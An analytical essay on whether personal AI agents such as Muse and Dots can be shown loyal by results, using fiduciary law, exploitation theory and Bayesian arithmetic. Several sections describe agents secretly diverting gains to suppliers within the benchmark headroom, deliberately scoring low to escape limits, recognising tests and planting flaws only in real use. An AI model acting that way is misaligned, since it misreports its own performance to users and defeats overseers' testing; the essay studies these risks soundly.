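# Why beating every available benchmark does not show that a superhuman agent is loyal

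## Personal AI agents, their suppliers and the standards they are judged by

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or organisation (the user). It can read email, search the web, fill in forms, make bookings, buy things and negotiate, using accounts that the user has connected to it. Unlike a chatbot, which gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it, an agent takes the action itself, often long after the user has stopped watching. The user relies on the agent, but the company that builds or operates it (the supplier) decides how it works and expects to earn money from it.

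People have long relied on estate agents, brokers and fund managers in much the same way, and they mostly judge them by results, such as whether a house sold for more than the one next door or a fund beat the market index. These comparisons work fairly well when the adviser is only slightly better than the alternatives. But an AI agent could one day outperform every benchmark a user can find by such a large margin that it could pass part of the gain to its supplier without the user noticing.

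### What Dots and Muse do

Two agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released Muse on 8 September. According to Meta (2026), the user states a goal, and Muse draws up a plan and keeps working after the user has closed the app. It runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate. Meta's examples of the benefits to users include "selling a car for more" and a lower bill. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* reports that the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has cited a cable bill that Muse negotiated down by $85 a month. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it gives the user a list of everything it has done and plans to do.

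By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Shopping is the most common use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the average purchase is $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

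Three weeks after Muse, OpenAI released Dots, which run inside ChatGPT. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can work with more than 4,000 apps. It also looks for things to do without being asked. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays a story OpenAI often tells, in which a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, drew up the invoice and sent it once the tester agreed. Dots cost at least $100 a month at first. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and brought them to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

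PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another change with the same update: a Dot is now less likely to ask for permission its user has already given, though it still checks before important actions. Most users will welcome this, since an agent that asks about everything saves little time. But they will also review fewer of the agent's individual choices and rely more on outcomes.

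### How a supplier can gain from an agent's choices

The plainest way is to take a cut of each sale. Meta charges nothing for ordinary use of Muse because, as Zuckerberg has explained, "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions." According to International Business Times, press reports indicate that merchants, not shoppers, would pay this fee. Meta's existing apps bring in several hundred dollars a year for each American user, and Zuckerberg told investors that he expects Muse to bring in more. OpenAI has tried the same thing. In early 2026, PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* reported a charge on purchases that shoppers completed inside ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that checkout in the spring and pursued retailers' advertising budgets instead, according to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*.

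Advertising is a second source of income. Once the agent does the choosing, a brand needs to be among the options the agent considers rather than catch the shopper's eye. OpenAI has not ruled out ads in Dots, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, though it says that it wants to get the unpaid experience right first and that it does not use information from a user's Dot to target ads. A spokesperson said that the factors a Dot considers when it shops include price, availability and reviews, but did not disclose how much each counts.

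A supplier also gains when its agent sends the user to the supplier's other services, which for large suppliers can include payment systems, shopping sites, storage and more expensive subscriptions. Dots can already pay through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet in the United States. An agent that needs a tool for a task can pick its supplier's tool, and the user may never learn that a cheaper or better one was available.

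An agent works better the more accounts its user connects, and the data that passes through those accounts can also help the supplier improve its models. Muse users can opt out of this use of their data, but Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reports that the setting allowing it was on by default in its test. OpenAI may also train on what personal-plan Dots do, depending on the user's settings. Meta says Muse keeps conversations away from its advertising systems. Even so, a supplier that values data has a motive to build an agent that asks for more access than the task needs.

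Users' lasting dependence also earns a supplier money, but more slowly. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that the change could increase people's reliance on it and its access to their lives. A Dot that has learned a family's habits over two years is hard to replace with a rival's agent that starts from nothing. An agent could also choose to deepen that dependence, for instance by arranging a user's records so that only the supplier's software handles them well.

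These motives and openings don't prove that Dots or Muse steers anyone, and some ways of earning money give the supplier a reason to serve the user. Meta is considering charging a fee when Muse saves its user money, according to the company's president, Dina Powell McCormick. Meta would then earn more when the user saved more. Someone would still have to decide what the user would have paid without Muse, which again means comparing results.

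### Shopify's commission to agent developers

The best-documented case of a payment tied to an agent's choice comes from Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of millions of merchants. In 2026 it opened its tools so that any developer's agent could reach those merchants (Shopify, 2026). It now also offers to pay the developers, on terms set out in its developer documentation page *Earn with promoted placements*. The scheme is a preview that developers enter by invitation after joining a waiting list, and the rates and technical details may change before general release.

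A developer signs up with Shopify and switches on commission for the catalogue that its agent searches. The agent then sends a query, such as "trail running shoes". Shopify returns a ranked list that may mix products that pay a commission (promoted placements) with products that don't. Each promoted product is listed with the percentage that the developer will earn on it. If the user buys through the link within seven days, Shopify pays the developer at least 0.3% of the value of every eligible item in the order.

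A store can add to that rate by running a paid campaign. In Shopify's example, the total for one pair of shoes is 1.5%. Shopify pays the extra amount only if the buyer completes the purchase in Shop, Shopify's own app and website, so the links for these products lead to Shop instead of the store's own site. The extra amount applies only to campaigns in the United States and in dollars. There is no payment for products from merchants outside Shopify.

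On a $200 purchase, the base rate comes to 60 cents and the higher rate to three dollars. These amounts are small for one order but add up across millions.

The change from a flat commission rate to a varying one matters more than the size of either. In the July version of the page, every eligible product paid the same 0.3%, and Shopify told developers that they did not need to compare rates between products. By late October the rates differed, and the agent received each one alongside the product's price and reviews. Search Engine Journal (2026) concluded that the scheme now rewards an agent for favouring products with higher commissions and for steering shoppers to Shop to complete the purchase. The scheme thus serves two of the motives above, earning a commission for the developer and bringing traffic to Shopify's own service.

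There are several reasons not to call this a scandal. Shopify tells developers to label promoted products and to disclose, before the buyer acts, that they may earn a commission. It names no developer that has joined. Search Engine Journal points out that Shopify's documentation does not specify whether a higher commission moves a product up the list. How an agent uses the commission figure depends on its model and its developer's instructions, and finding out would take experiments. If the agent would have picked the same shoes at the same price without the commission, the user is no worse off. The user loses if the commission changes the agent's choice or, less obviously, if a capable agent could have negotiated those three dollars as a discount but left them with its developer.

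### Selling a family business

Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a family business. The best human advisers would get $1.0 million for it. The agent could get $1.6 million, because it can look into far more buyers than any adviser could and negotiate with all of them at once. Instead, it sells to a buyer who pays $1.3 million and also makes a side deal worth $0.3 million to the agent's supplier, perhaps a long contract for computing services. The user knows what the advisers would have got and what the business sold for, and by that comparison the agent did 30% better than the best alternative.

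| Term | Meaning | In the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The best comparison result the user can observe | 1.0 million |
| Achievable value | The most the agent could have obtained for the user on the task | 1.6 million |
| Headroom | Achievable value minus the benchmark | 0.6 million |
| Diversion | Value the agent could have secured for the user but steered to its supplier without the user's informed consent | 0.3 million |
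| Shortfall | Achievable value minus what the user received | 0.3 million |

In AI research, a "benchmark" usually means a standard set of test tasks. Here it can also mean a human expert's result, a market index or a weaker AI's result, provided that the user can see it.

The user normally has no way to observe achievable value. Someone selling a common model of car can look up what similar cars have sold for and estimate the highest price they could expect, but a family business has no close equivalent. To know that 1.6 million was possible, the user would have to know about an offer the agent never pursued, and a list of the agent's actions, such as the one Muse keeps, might not include it.

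Diversion and shortfall are equal in this sale because the agent makes no mistakes. If an agent with no side deal searched carelessly, missed the best buyer and sold for 1.3 million, the shortfall would be 0.3 million and the diversion would be zero. The diversion in this sale would also be zero if the supplier had explained the side deal and what it would cost, and the user had accepted 1.3 million on those terms, because the user would have agreed to give up the 0.3 million.

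A relative performance standard is a test in a contract or law that an agent passes by doing at least as well as a stated comparison, such as "no worse than a competent human broker". The agent in the example exceeds this standard by 0.3 million. Yet it is not loyal, if loyalty means acting for the user's interest within the delegated task without letting the supplier's interest influence the choice. The law requires more than this short definition.

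### What "superhuman" means, and how far off it is

Here, an agent is superhuman at a task if it could get more for the user than any human adviser or public tool the user can compare it with. The headroom on the task must be large, but the agent's other abilities don't matter, so a superhuman negotiator might be a mediocre tax planner.

OpenAI measures its agents' everyday usefulness with a test called LifeVal, which covers errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries. About 100 experienced users helped to write the scenarios and the criteria for success. GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, scored 80% overall, against 49.3% for the older GPT-5.2, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı*. Astra scored higher on some scenarios, with 93.1% for finding a nursery after a house move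 and 98% for coordinating volunteers before a flood. These scores measure how fully an agent meets standards that people have set, not how far it could exceed them. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes an earlier test, GDPval, that also uses human work as its standard. It covers 44 occupations and takes its tasks from the real work of experienced professionals.

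Meta and OpenAI both warn that their current agents make mistakes, and Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, which shuts the agent out of a large part of the retail market. Neither Dots nor Muse is likely to sell a family business for 60% more than the best human advisers would get. Agents that far ahead of people at everything are still hypothetical, but the jump in LifeVal scores from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra is a reason to work out their implications before they arrive.

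## What loyalty requires beyond good results

Whether an agent is loyal depends on how it chooses. Suppose it has several options and estimates the value of each to the user, *u*, taking account of everything the user has asked for. Each option also brings the supplier some gain, *s*. The agent is loyal if it picks an option with the highest estimated *u* and would have picked the same one whatever the values of *s* had been.

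Loyalty has to cover the agent's search as well as its final choice. An agent selling a family business, for instance, could never contact the best buyer and then truthfully recommend the best offer it had collected. The user can also change the task. If they tell the agent to favour its supplier's partners in return for a cheaper subscription, doing so becomes part of the job.

### Competence, benefit and honesty

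Because the definition refers to the agent's own estimates, an agent can be loyal and wrong. An agent that recommends a house with a bad roof because it misread the survey has served its user poorly, but it hasn't put anyone else's interests first. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has a separate duty of care for such failures. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that an agent must show the care and competence normal for agents in its position, and that one with special skills must act with care that fits those skills. By that standard, a superhuman negotiator that did only as well as a good human broker might be careless even if it was loyal.

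A user can also benefit from a disloyal choice. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who tells an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one with all the right features for $350, although another vendor sells the identical model for $300. In one version, the agent prefers the more expensive vendor because that vendor campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause in line with the agent's training. In another, the agent's company has a deal with the vendor, perhaps for a commission. Either way, the user pays $100 less than their limit but $50 more than necessary. In the first version, the agent's company gains nothing, but the choice is still disloyal because the agent puts its own cause ahead of the user's interest.

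The law requires an agent to do everything within the relationship for the benefit of the principal, the person it acts for. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a client who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the client $10,000 and keeps the difference. The client gets the widgets at the expected price, but the $1,000 saving also belongs to the client, because the agent made it while working for them.

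Honesty doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl want them to add loyalty. An agent could buy the $350 phonograph because of the commission and still accurately report the price, the vendor and the commission. Conversely, an agent that hid a failed negotiation to spare its user worry would be dishonest without favouring anyone else.

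### Keech, Boardman and the profits of a position

The law holds fiduciaries to a stricter standard than the definition above. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, has undertaken to act for another person in circumstances that call for single-minded loyalty. The classic case is *Keech v Sandford*, which the English Court of Chancery decided in 1726. A man had left the lease of a market's profits in trust for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he would have had no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and a child could not give a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the lease for himself.

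The child lost nothing by this, since the landlord would not have granted him the lease anyway. The Lord Chancellor, Lord King, still ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over his profits since the renewal. King said he was not accusing the trustee of fraud and conceded that it might seem hard to make a trustee "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. Hicks (2010), in *The Remedial Principle of Keech v. Sandford Reconsidered*, thinks King probably did not look into fraud, because he considered it irrelevant to the outcome.

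The leading modern case is *Boardman v Phipps* (1966). A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, a member of the family, attended the company's annual meeting on the trust's behalf and left convinced that someone needed to take control of it. One trustee, an accountant named Fox, said he would not consider buying the shares for the trust under any circumstances. The two men therefore bought a majority stake themselves, and Fox later testified that he had been "only too glad".

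The plan made the trust £47,000 on the shares it already held and made the two men £75,000 on theirs. The trust did far better than it would have done if the men had left the company alone. But they had not got the fully informed consent of all the beneficiaries, and Phipps's brother John sued. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the men had to disclose their profit and pay it over, even though they had acted in good faith. The courts did let them keep a generous allowance for their work and skill. Lord Upjohn, who dissented, thought that no reasonable person would have seen a real possibility of conflict once the trustees had ruled out buying the shares.

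Neither case clearly involved diverting a gain from the principal. The trustee in *Keech* could not have got the lease for the child, and Boardman could not have bought the shares for the trust because its trustee refused to have them. The legal duty therefore covers any profit a fiduciary makes from the position without consent, even one the principal could not have had.

In 2025 three businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to relax this rule. They had taken a business opportunity from the firms they worked for and made $179 million from it. After a 25% allowance for their work, they owed $134 million (Taylor Wessing, 2025). They argued that fiduciaries should be able to keep a profit they could have made without breaching any duty. All seven justices dismissed the appeal in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, explained that such profits belong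 to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes them.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, extends this reasoning to companies that develop AI assistants. He argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. If a trustee puts the trust's money into a business that also pays her, she has broken her duty even when the investment does well, since nobody can rely on a judgment made under such a conflict. Lange doesn't object to developers making money, and he accepts that a company unable to remove a conflict may neutralise it, so that it no longer affects decisions about users.

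That exception could matter more for software than it has for trustees. A tester can run the same AI agent on the same task with and without a commission and compare its choices, whereas nobody can rerun a trustee's decision with her private stake removed. However, an agent that recognised the test might behave differently than it would in real use.

### Why it matters what the agent would have done

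Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) argues that some of the things people value in one another require more than a good result in the circumstances that happen to arise. Suppose a friend helps you move house, and so does a neighbour who hopes to get your old sofa. They may carry the same number of boxes, but only the friend would have come if there had been no sofa. On Pettit's account, friendship requires that the friend would also have helped if it had been less convenient or if they had felt less like it. Similarly, an honest person would have told the truth even if lying had benefited them more.

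A loyal friend can refuse to help you in some situations, such as when you are doing something terrible. But their help can't depend on the wrong things, such as their own advantage.

If an agent buys the best phonograph because it pays the highest commission, the user has the right phonograph but not a loyal agent, because the agent would have bought a worse one if that had paid more.

In routine shopping, users probably care mostly about getting good purchases, not about the agent's friendship. For them, what the agent would have done in other circumstances matters mainly as a clue to what it will do next time. But even a user who cares only about future purchases needs to know how the agent behaves when its supplier's interest differs from their own, and purchases for which the two interests coincided don't show this.

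### Can a user who is better off complain?

Many people will find these standards too demanding. The agent got the owner of the family business $1.3 million, while the best human advisers would have got them $1.0 million. We normally harm people by leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and this owner is better off than under any alternative open to them. The supplier had no duty to build the agent or offer it to anyone. If it had to give up its side deals, it might withdraw the agent, and the owner would be back to $1.0 million. A shopper who is happy with a coat doesn't ask for a share of the shop's margin, and on this argument the owner has no more reason to care what the supplier made. Some legal theorists would go further. Lange notes that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which are the terms the parties would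 have agreed to if they had bargained over the matter. If owners would gladly accept $1.3 million and a side deal, then on this view a duty of loyalty has nothing left to protect.

Philosophers have examined this kind of argument in a debate about mutually beneficial exploitation. In an English shipping case of 1903, the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in danger. The ship's master agreed, and a court later reduced the payment to £200. Both sides were better off with the rescue at £1,000 than without it. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996), the standard work on the subject, argues that such a deal can still be exploitative if one side takes an unfair share of the gain. Wertheimer judges fairness by the price the two would have reached in a competitive market, where neither could take advantage of the other's special need. If several equally capable agents had competed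 to sell the business, they would have bid down what they took, and the owner would probably have kept most of the $1.6 million. By that test, the supplier's $0.3 million looks unfair.

But Wertheimer also took seriously what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, which favours the supplier. If someone is free to refuse a deal that benefits both sides, and both agree to it, it is hard to see how making the deal could be worse than refusing it. Matt Zwolinski used this claim in 2008 to defend traders who raise prices after a disaster, since they do more for the victims than people who sell them nothing.

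Ruth Sample, one of Wertheimer's critics, holds that profiting from people's need can be a failure of respect even when it improves their position. An example from Joe Horton (2017) casts doubt on the comparison with doing nothing. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both of them, but will lose both arms either way. The passer-by may walk on, because nobody has to make such a sacrifice. Yet it seems clearly wrong to make the sacrifice and save only one child, even though that leaves neither child worse off than walking on would have.

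But saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from the passer-by, whereas choosing the better buyer would cost the supplier $300,000, so Horton's example can't settle the matter by itself. More importantly, the supplier accepted the job. The nonworseness claim applies to someone who is free to refuse, and an agent that has agreed to get the owner the best price is no longer free to hold it back. The claim also applies only when both sides agree to the terms. The ship's master knew what the tug was charging, but the owner didn't know about the side deal.

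Whether the supplier was loyal depends largely on what it promised. If it had promised only to beat the best human adviser, and had said plainly that it would keep whatever it could make above that, the owner would have no complaint about loyalty.

A defender of the supplier could reply that the owner would have agreed to the side deal anyway, but an owner who knew about it could also have asked for a better price. The English Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005). Two sisters had bought a hotel with a business partner who was supposed to contribute £500,000. Instead of paying in cash, he set off a debt the seller owed him, and he also took a commission for arranging the purchase. The trial judge found that if the sisters had known, they would still have gone ahead but would have demanded a larger share of the profit. The court made the partner give up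 his whole share.

### Fees, commissions and other hard cases

Suppose a loyal agent sells the business for $1.6 million and its supplier openly charges 30% of the price. The fee is $480,000 and the owner keeps $1.12 million, which is $180,000 less than they got from the disloyal agent. But no money has been diverted, because the owner agreed to the fee before the work began, when the supplier was still entitled to bargain for itself. The owner may think 30% is too much, and Wertheimer's test might support that view, but that is a complaint about the price. The owner can also work out from the sale price exactly what the supplier took, which they could not do with the disloyal agent.

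An open fee doesn't make an agent loyal, though. With a 30% fee, the supplier earns an extra $90,000 by finding the better buyer, compared with $300,000 from the side deal.

An undisclosed commission is harder to judge if the agent would have made the same purchase at the same price without it. By the definition at the start of this section, the choice was loyal. A fiduciary would still have to hand over the commission, but a supplier may not be a fiduciary. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, which they disclosed only in part or not at all. The court held that the dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty. It reasoned that a dealer was obviously trying to sell a car, and that an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically. One customer,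 Mr Johnson, recovered the commission under consumer credit law instead. The commission was 25% of the sum he borrowed, and his documents gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing freely from a panel of lenders.

A personal agent is more like a buyer's broker than the dealers were. It has no car of its own to sell, and it can spend the user's money through the user's accounts, whereas the dealers had no authority to make contracts for their customers. But suppliers write their own terms of service, and *Hopcraft* requires courts to consider contract terms carefully before they find a duty of loyalty. A supplier that openly earns money from each sale could also argue that users knew it had an interest of its own. Lange argues instead that a company that designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user has undertaken to act for the user, even if its terms disclaim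 this.

When two options are equally good for the user, an agent may pick the one that pays its supplier a commission. This costs the user nothing, but it is slightly disloyal, because the agent favoured its supplier when it could have tossed a coin or asked the user. The greater danger is that the supplier influences what counts as a tie. An agent that treats every difference below 1% as a tie, and always breaks ties in its supplier's favour, can cost its user up to $2 on a $200 purchase. The options are also not equal if the agent could have negotiated for the user to receive the commission as a discount.

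Data raises a different problem, since a supplier can reuse what its agent learns without taking it away from the user. A supplier that reads the owner's emails during the sale might use them to improve how its agents negotiate in general, or it might use the owner's lowest acceptable price when another of its agents bargains for a buyer. The owner could rightly call the use of their lowest price a betrayal, but it is less clear whether general improvement is one. The Law Lords in *Boardman* disagreed about whether information counts as property, and Lord Upjohn would have let trustees use what they learn in the role for their own benefit unless it is confidential. In a separate opinion in *Rukhadze*, Lord Leggatt proposed a rule that a fiduciary must not use the principal's information for the fiduciary's own benefit, which would seem to prohibit both uses unless the owner had consented.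 Consent requires full disclosure of the material facts, which a setting left on by default probably does not provide.

Finally, an informed user might prefer a disloyal agent because it is better at the job. If a loyal agent would sell the business for $1.1 million and a disloyal one would sell it for $1.3 million, most owners would sensibly choose the disloyal one. There is no diversion if the supplier has told them what it will keep and what that will cost them. But an owner who has been told only that the agent "may favour partners" knows that it will get them $200,000 more than the loyal one, but not that it could have got them another $300,000.

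## Why a loyal agent and a diverting agent pass the same test

The owner who sold a business for $1.3 million, when the best human advisers would have got $1.0 million, knows that the agent did well but not whether it did its best. The argument that results alone can't settle this has five premises:

1. The agent could get the user more than the benchmark.
2. The user sees the result and the benchmark, but not the achievable value.
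3. The agent can steer some of the gain to its supplier.
4. The agent has a motive to do so.
5. The agent knows the benchmark, at least roughly.

An agent has a motive in this sense if its training or instructions make it more likely to choose an option when that option benefits its supplier. The agent doesn't need to have feelings or a plan.

### How much an agent can divert and still pass

The user receives the achievable value minus the shortfall. If the agent is fully capable, meaning that it makes no mistakes and overlooks nothing, the only shortfall is what it diverts:

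result = achievable value − diversion

The agent passes if the result is at least as high as the benchmark. Putting the two together, it passes whenever

diversion ≤ achievable value − benchmark

and the right-hand side is the headroom. In the family-business sale the headroom is $0.6 million, so the agent could have diverted twice as much as it did and still matched the best human advisers. An agent that makes mistakes has less room, because its mistakes and its diversion together have to fit within the headroom. If it lost $0.2 million by overlooking a buyer, it could divert only $0.4 million.

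The room for diversion grows with the agent's lead. With the benchmark at $1.0 million, the limits are:

| Achievable value | Largest diversion that still passes | Share of achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| $1.05 million | $0.05 million | 5% |
| $1.2 million | $0.2 million | 17% |
| $1.6 million | $0.6 million | 38% |
| $3.0 million | $2.0 million | 67% |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and they stop growing if the benchmark improves as fast as the agent does, for example through better public tools.

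The user sees the exact sale price and knows that it beat the benchmark, but may still be unable to tell whether the agent was loyal. A loyal agent would deliver $1.3 million if no buyer would pay more. A disloyal one would deliver the same sum if it found a buyer at $1.6 million and diverted $0.3 million, or found one at $2.0 million and diverted $0.7 million. An agent that always took everything above the benchmark might be detected, because its results would bunch just above what human advisers get. A more careful agent could imitate the results of a loyal but less able one.

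A diverting agent can pass the same test as a loyal one because an agent can perform below its ability but not above it. An agent that could get $1.6 million can deliver $1.3 million, but one that could get only $1.3 million can't deliver $1.6 million. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use this asymmetry as the basis for a theory of how to manage AI agents.

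Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves more generally that if two kinds of agent would produce the same observations under a test, nobody can tell them apart from those observations, however many they collect. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it means that a user needs evidence other than a longer record of sales that beat the benchmark to find out whether an agent is loyal.

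### What a pass is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives how much a passed test should change the user's odds that the agent is loyal. The user multiplies the odds from before the test by the chance that a loyal agent would pass, divided by the chance that a diverting agent would pass.

Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be loyal or diverting. If both kinds of agent always pass the test, a pass multiplies the odds of loyalty by one, and the probability of loyalty stays at 50%. A user who started at 99% would stay at 99%. A pass is therefore evidence of neither loyalty nor disloyalty, and anyone who had good reasons to trust the agent before the sale still has them afterwards.

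Now suppose diverting agents sometimes take too much or misjudge the benchmark, so they pass only 80% of the time. After one pass, the odds of loyalty are 1 to 0.8, a probability of about 56%. The chance that a diverting agent passes ten independent tests is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so ten passes raise the probability of loyalty to about 90%.

That looks like good evidence, but only because the calculation left out careful diverting agents, which always stay within the headroom. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 500 are loyal, 250 are clumsy and 250 are careful:

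| Tests passed | Loyal agents left | Clumsy agents left | Careful agents left | Share that are loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 250 | 53% |
| 10 | 500 | 27 | 250 | 64% |
| 50 | 500 | 0 | 250 | 67% |

After 50 tests, the clumsy agents have been eliminated and the share of loyal agents has stopped rising. Clumsy agents may last longer than the table shows, because tests of the same agent are rarely independent. For example, an agent that takes too much only when it sells property could pass any number of tests on selling cars.

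Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, make a similar calculation for an AI that writes software. They also start with even odds that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has the wrong aims, and they assume that a misaligned AI would plant a security flaw in 1% of its tasks. If the AI completes 1,000 tests without a flaw, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But that figure depends on the AI misbehaving at a fixed rate. If it can tell tests from real use, it can behave well in every test and plant flaws later.

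This worry already applies to current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a perfect 0% when Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, but according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it had detected that it was being tested.

Making tests indistinguishable from real use solves much of this problem for software, because such tests catch many misaligned AIs and restrain the others. In one version of Kovařík and colleagues' model, the best strategy for a misaligned AI facing such tests is to plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in the next 10,000 tasks.

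They do much less for the owner of a family business. An expert who looks for a security flaw can find it, but the owner can't see the buyer that the agent passed over. Kovařík and colleagues allow for this by giving the AI a third option besides behaving well and misbehaving openly, which is to serve its own aims in a way the evaluator can't distinguish from good behaviour. A misaligned AI with that option never really behaves well. Diversion within the headroom is such an option, and an agent can use it in every test without having to detect whether the sale is real.

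### What a failure is worth

So far we have assumed that loyal agents always pass. But real agents make mistakes, and some loyal ones will do worse than a good human adviser. Suppose a loyal but mediocre agent passes 70% of the time and a careful diverting agent always passes. A pass then lowers the probability that the agent is loyal from 50% to 41%. A failure proves that the agent is loyal, because the careful diverting agent never fails.

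If some diverting agents are clumsy, a failure is harder to interpret. The agent may have taken too much, been careless, or faced a bad market that month, so the failure may not reflect any aim. In 2026 Anthropic asked whether future AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

A user who drops every agent that fails the test will tend to drop loyal agents of middling ability and keep careful agents that divert. This policy doesn't select for loyalty, but it isn't necessarily bad, since the agents the user keeps may make them more money.

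### Objections to the premises

Any of the five premises can fail in practice. The first two fail when the user knows the maximum a task could yield, or can see what an equally capable rival would have achieved. The other three need more discussion.

**A supplier that charges a flat fee may have no direct financial motive to divert.** OpenAI earns the same $20 subscription whichever pair of shoes a Dot buys, if it takes no commission. Some of the other motives remain, such as gaining data and deepening the user's dependence. A flat fee also gives the supplier a reason to skimp, because contacting another hundred buyers uses computing power and brings in no extra money.

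*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold mine to illustrate the problem. The owner can see how much gold comes out but not how hard the miner works. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks off, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

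*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay does not influence AI agents. It could still influence their suppliers, but only if the user knew what to reward. The mine owner knows that $2,000 is the larger find, but the owner of the family business doesn't know whether $1.3 million is a good price.

**The training that makes an agent skilled may also make it loyal.** OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Researchers trained models on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. As training went on, the models behaved better on all of the chat-based tests, including one for deception, except a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. Results were more mixed when the models acted as agents, and the researchers didn't rule out that the models had learned to recognise tests.

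A supplier can also deliberately train for good character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. How well such training generalizes to new situations depends on how the supplier does it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), training a Claude model on ethical dilemmas much like those in a test reduced its misbehavior on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own dilemmas reduced misbehavior on the test just as much with far less data, and also improved the audit results. In related experiments, gains from training on documents about the constitution survived later training for other skills.

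These findings make a loyal superhuman agent more plausible, but none of the experiments measured whether a model would favour its supplier over its user. The supplier also chooses which character to train the model to have.

How much a test can achieve depends on whether abler AIs are more loyal. Bergemann and colleagues show this with a model in which a tester decides how much freedom to give an AI, such as a spending limit. If abler AIs have less biased aims, the tester can give the highest scorers the most freedom and do as well as if it knew each AI's bias, because the less able, more biased AIs can't fake a high score. If abler AIs are *more* biased, the tester would like to restrict them more, but they can deliberately score badly to escape the restrictions, so testing achieves no more than setting one limit for all. The user of a personal agent doesn't know which case applies, and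 a sale that beats the benchmark is consistent with both.

**Fear for its reputation may deter a supplier.** If exposure would cost a supplier $1 billion in lost business, a $300,000 diversion is worth the risk only when the chance of exposure is below 0.03%. Few companies could be that sure of keeping a secret. This gives strong reason to doubt that a large supplier would order its agents to make side deals like the one in the family-business sale. The argument is weaker for small amounts taken from many people. A supplier that took $3 on each of a billion purchases would gain $3 billion, though a practice on that scale would involve more employees and leave outsiders more data to analyse.

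Reputation also depends on what people can find out. Users who judge by results will give good reviews to any agent that beats human advisers, including a diverting one. An employee can leak an order to divert, but the agent may have diverted without being ordered to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that even developers can't be sure what their AI agents are optimising for.

The tests described in *Loyalty Capture* (2026) suggest that a supplier could also have a biased agent without asking for one. Eight leading models assessed an investment. The researchers changed only two sentences, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The models' advice shifted towards the personal interests of whoever supervised them. A personal agent's supervisor might well be its user, so this tendency could work in the user's favour.

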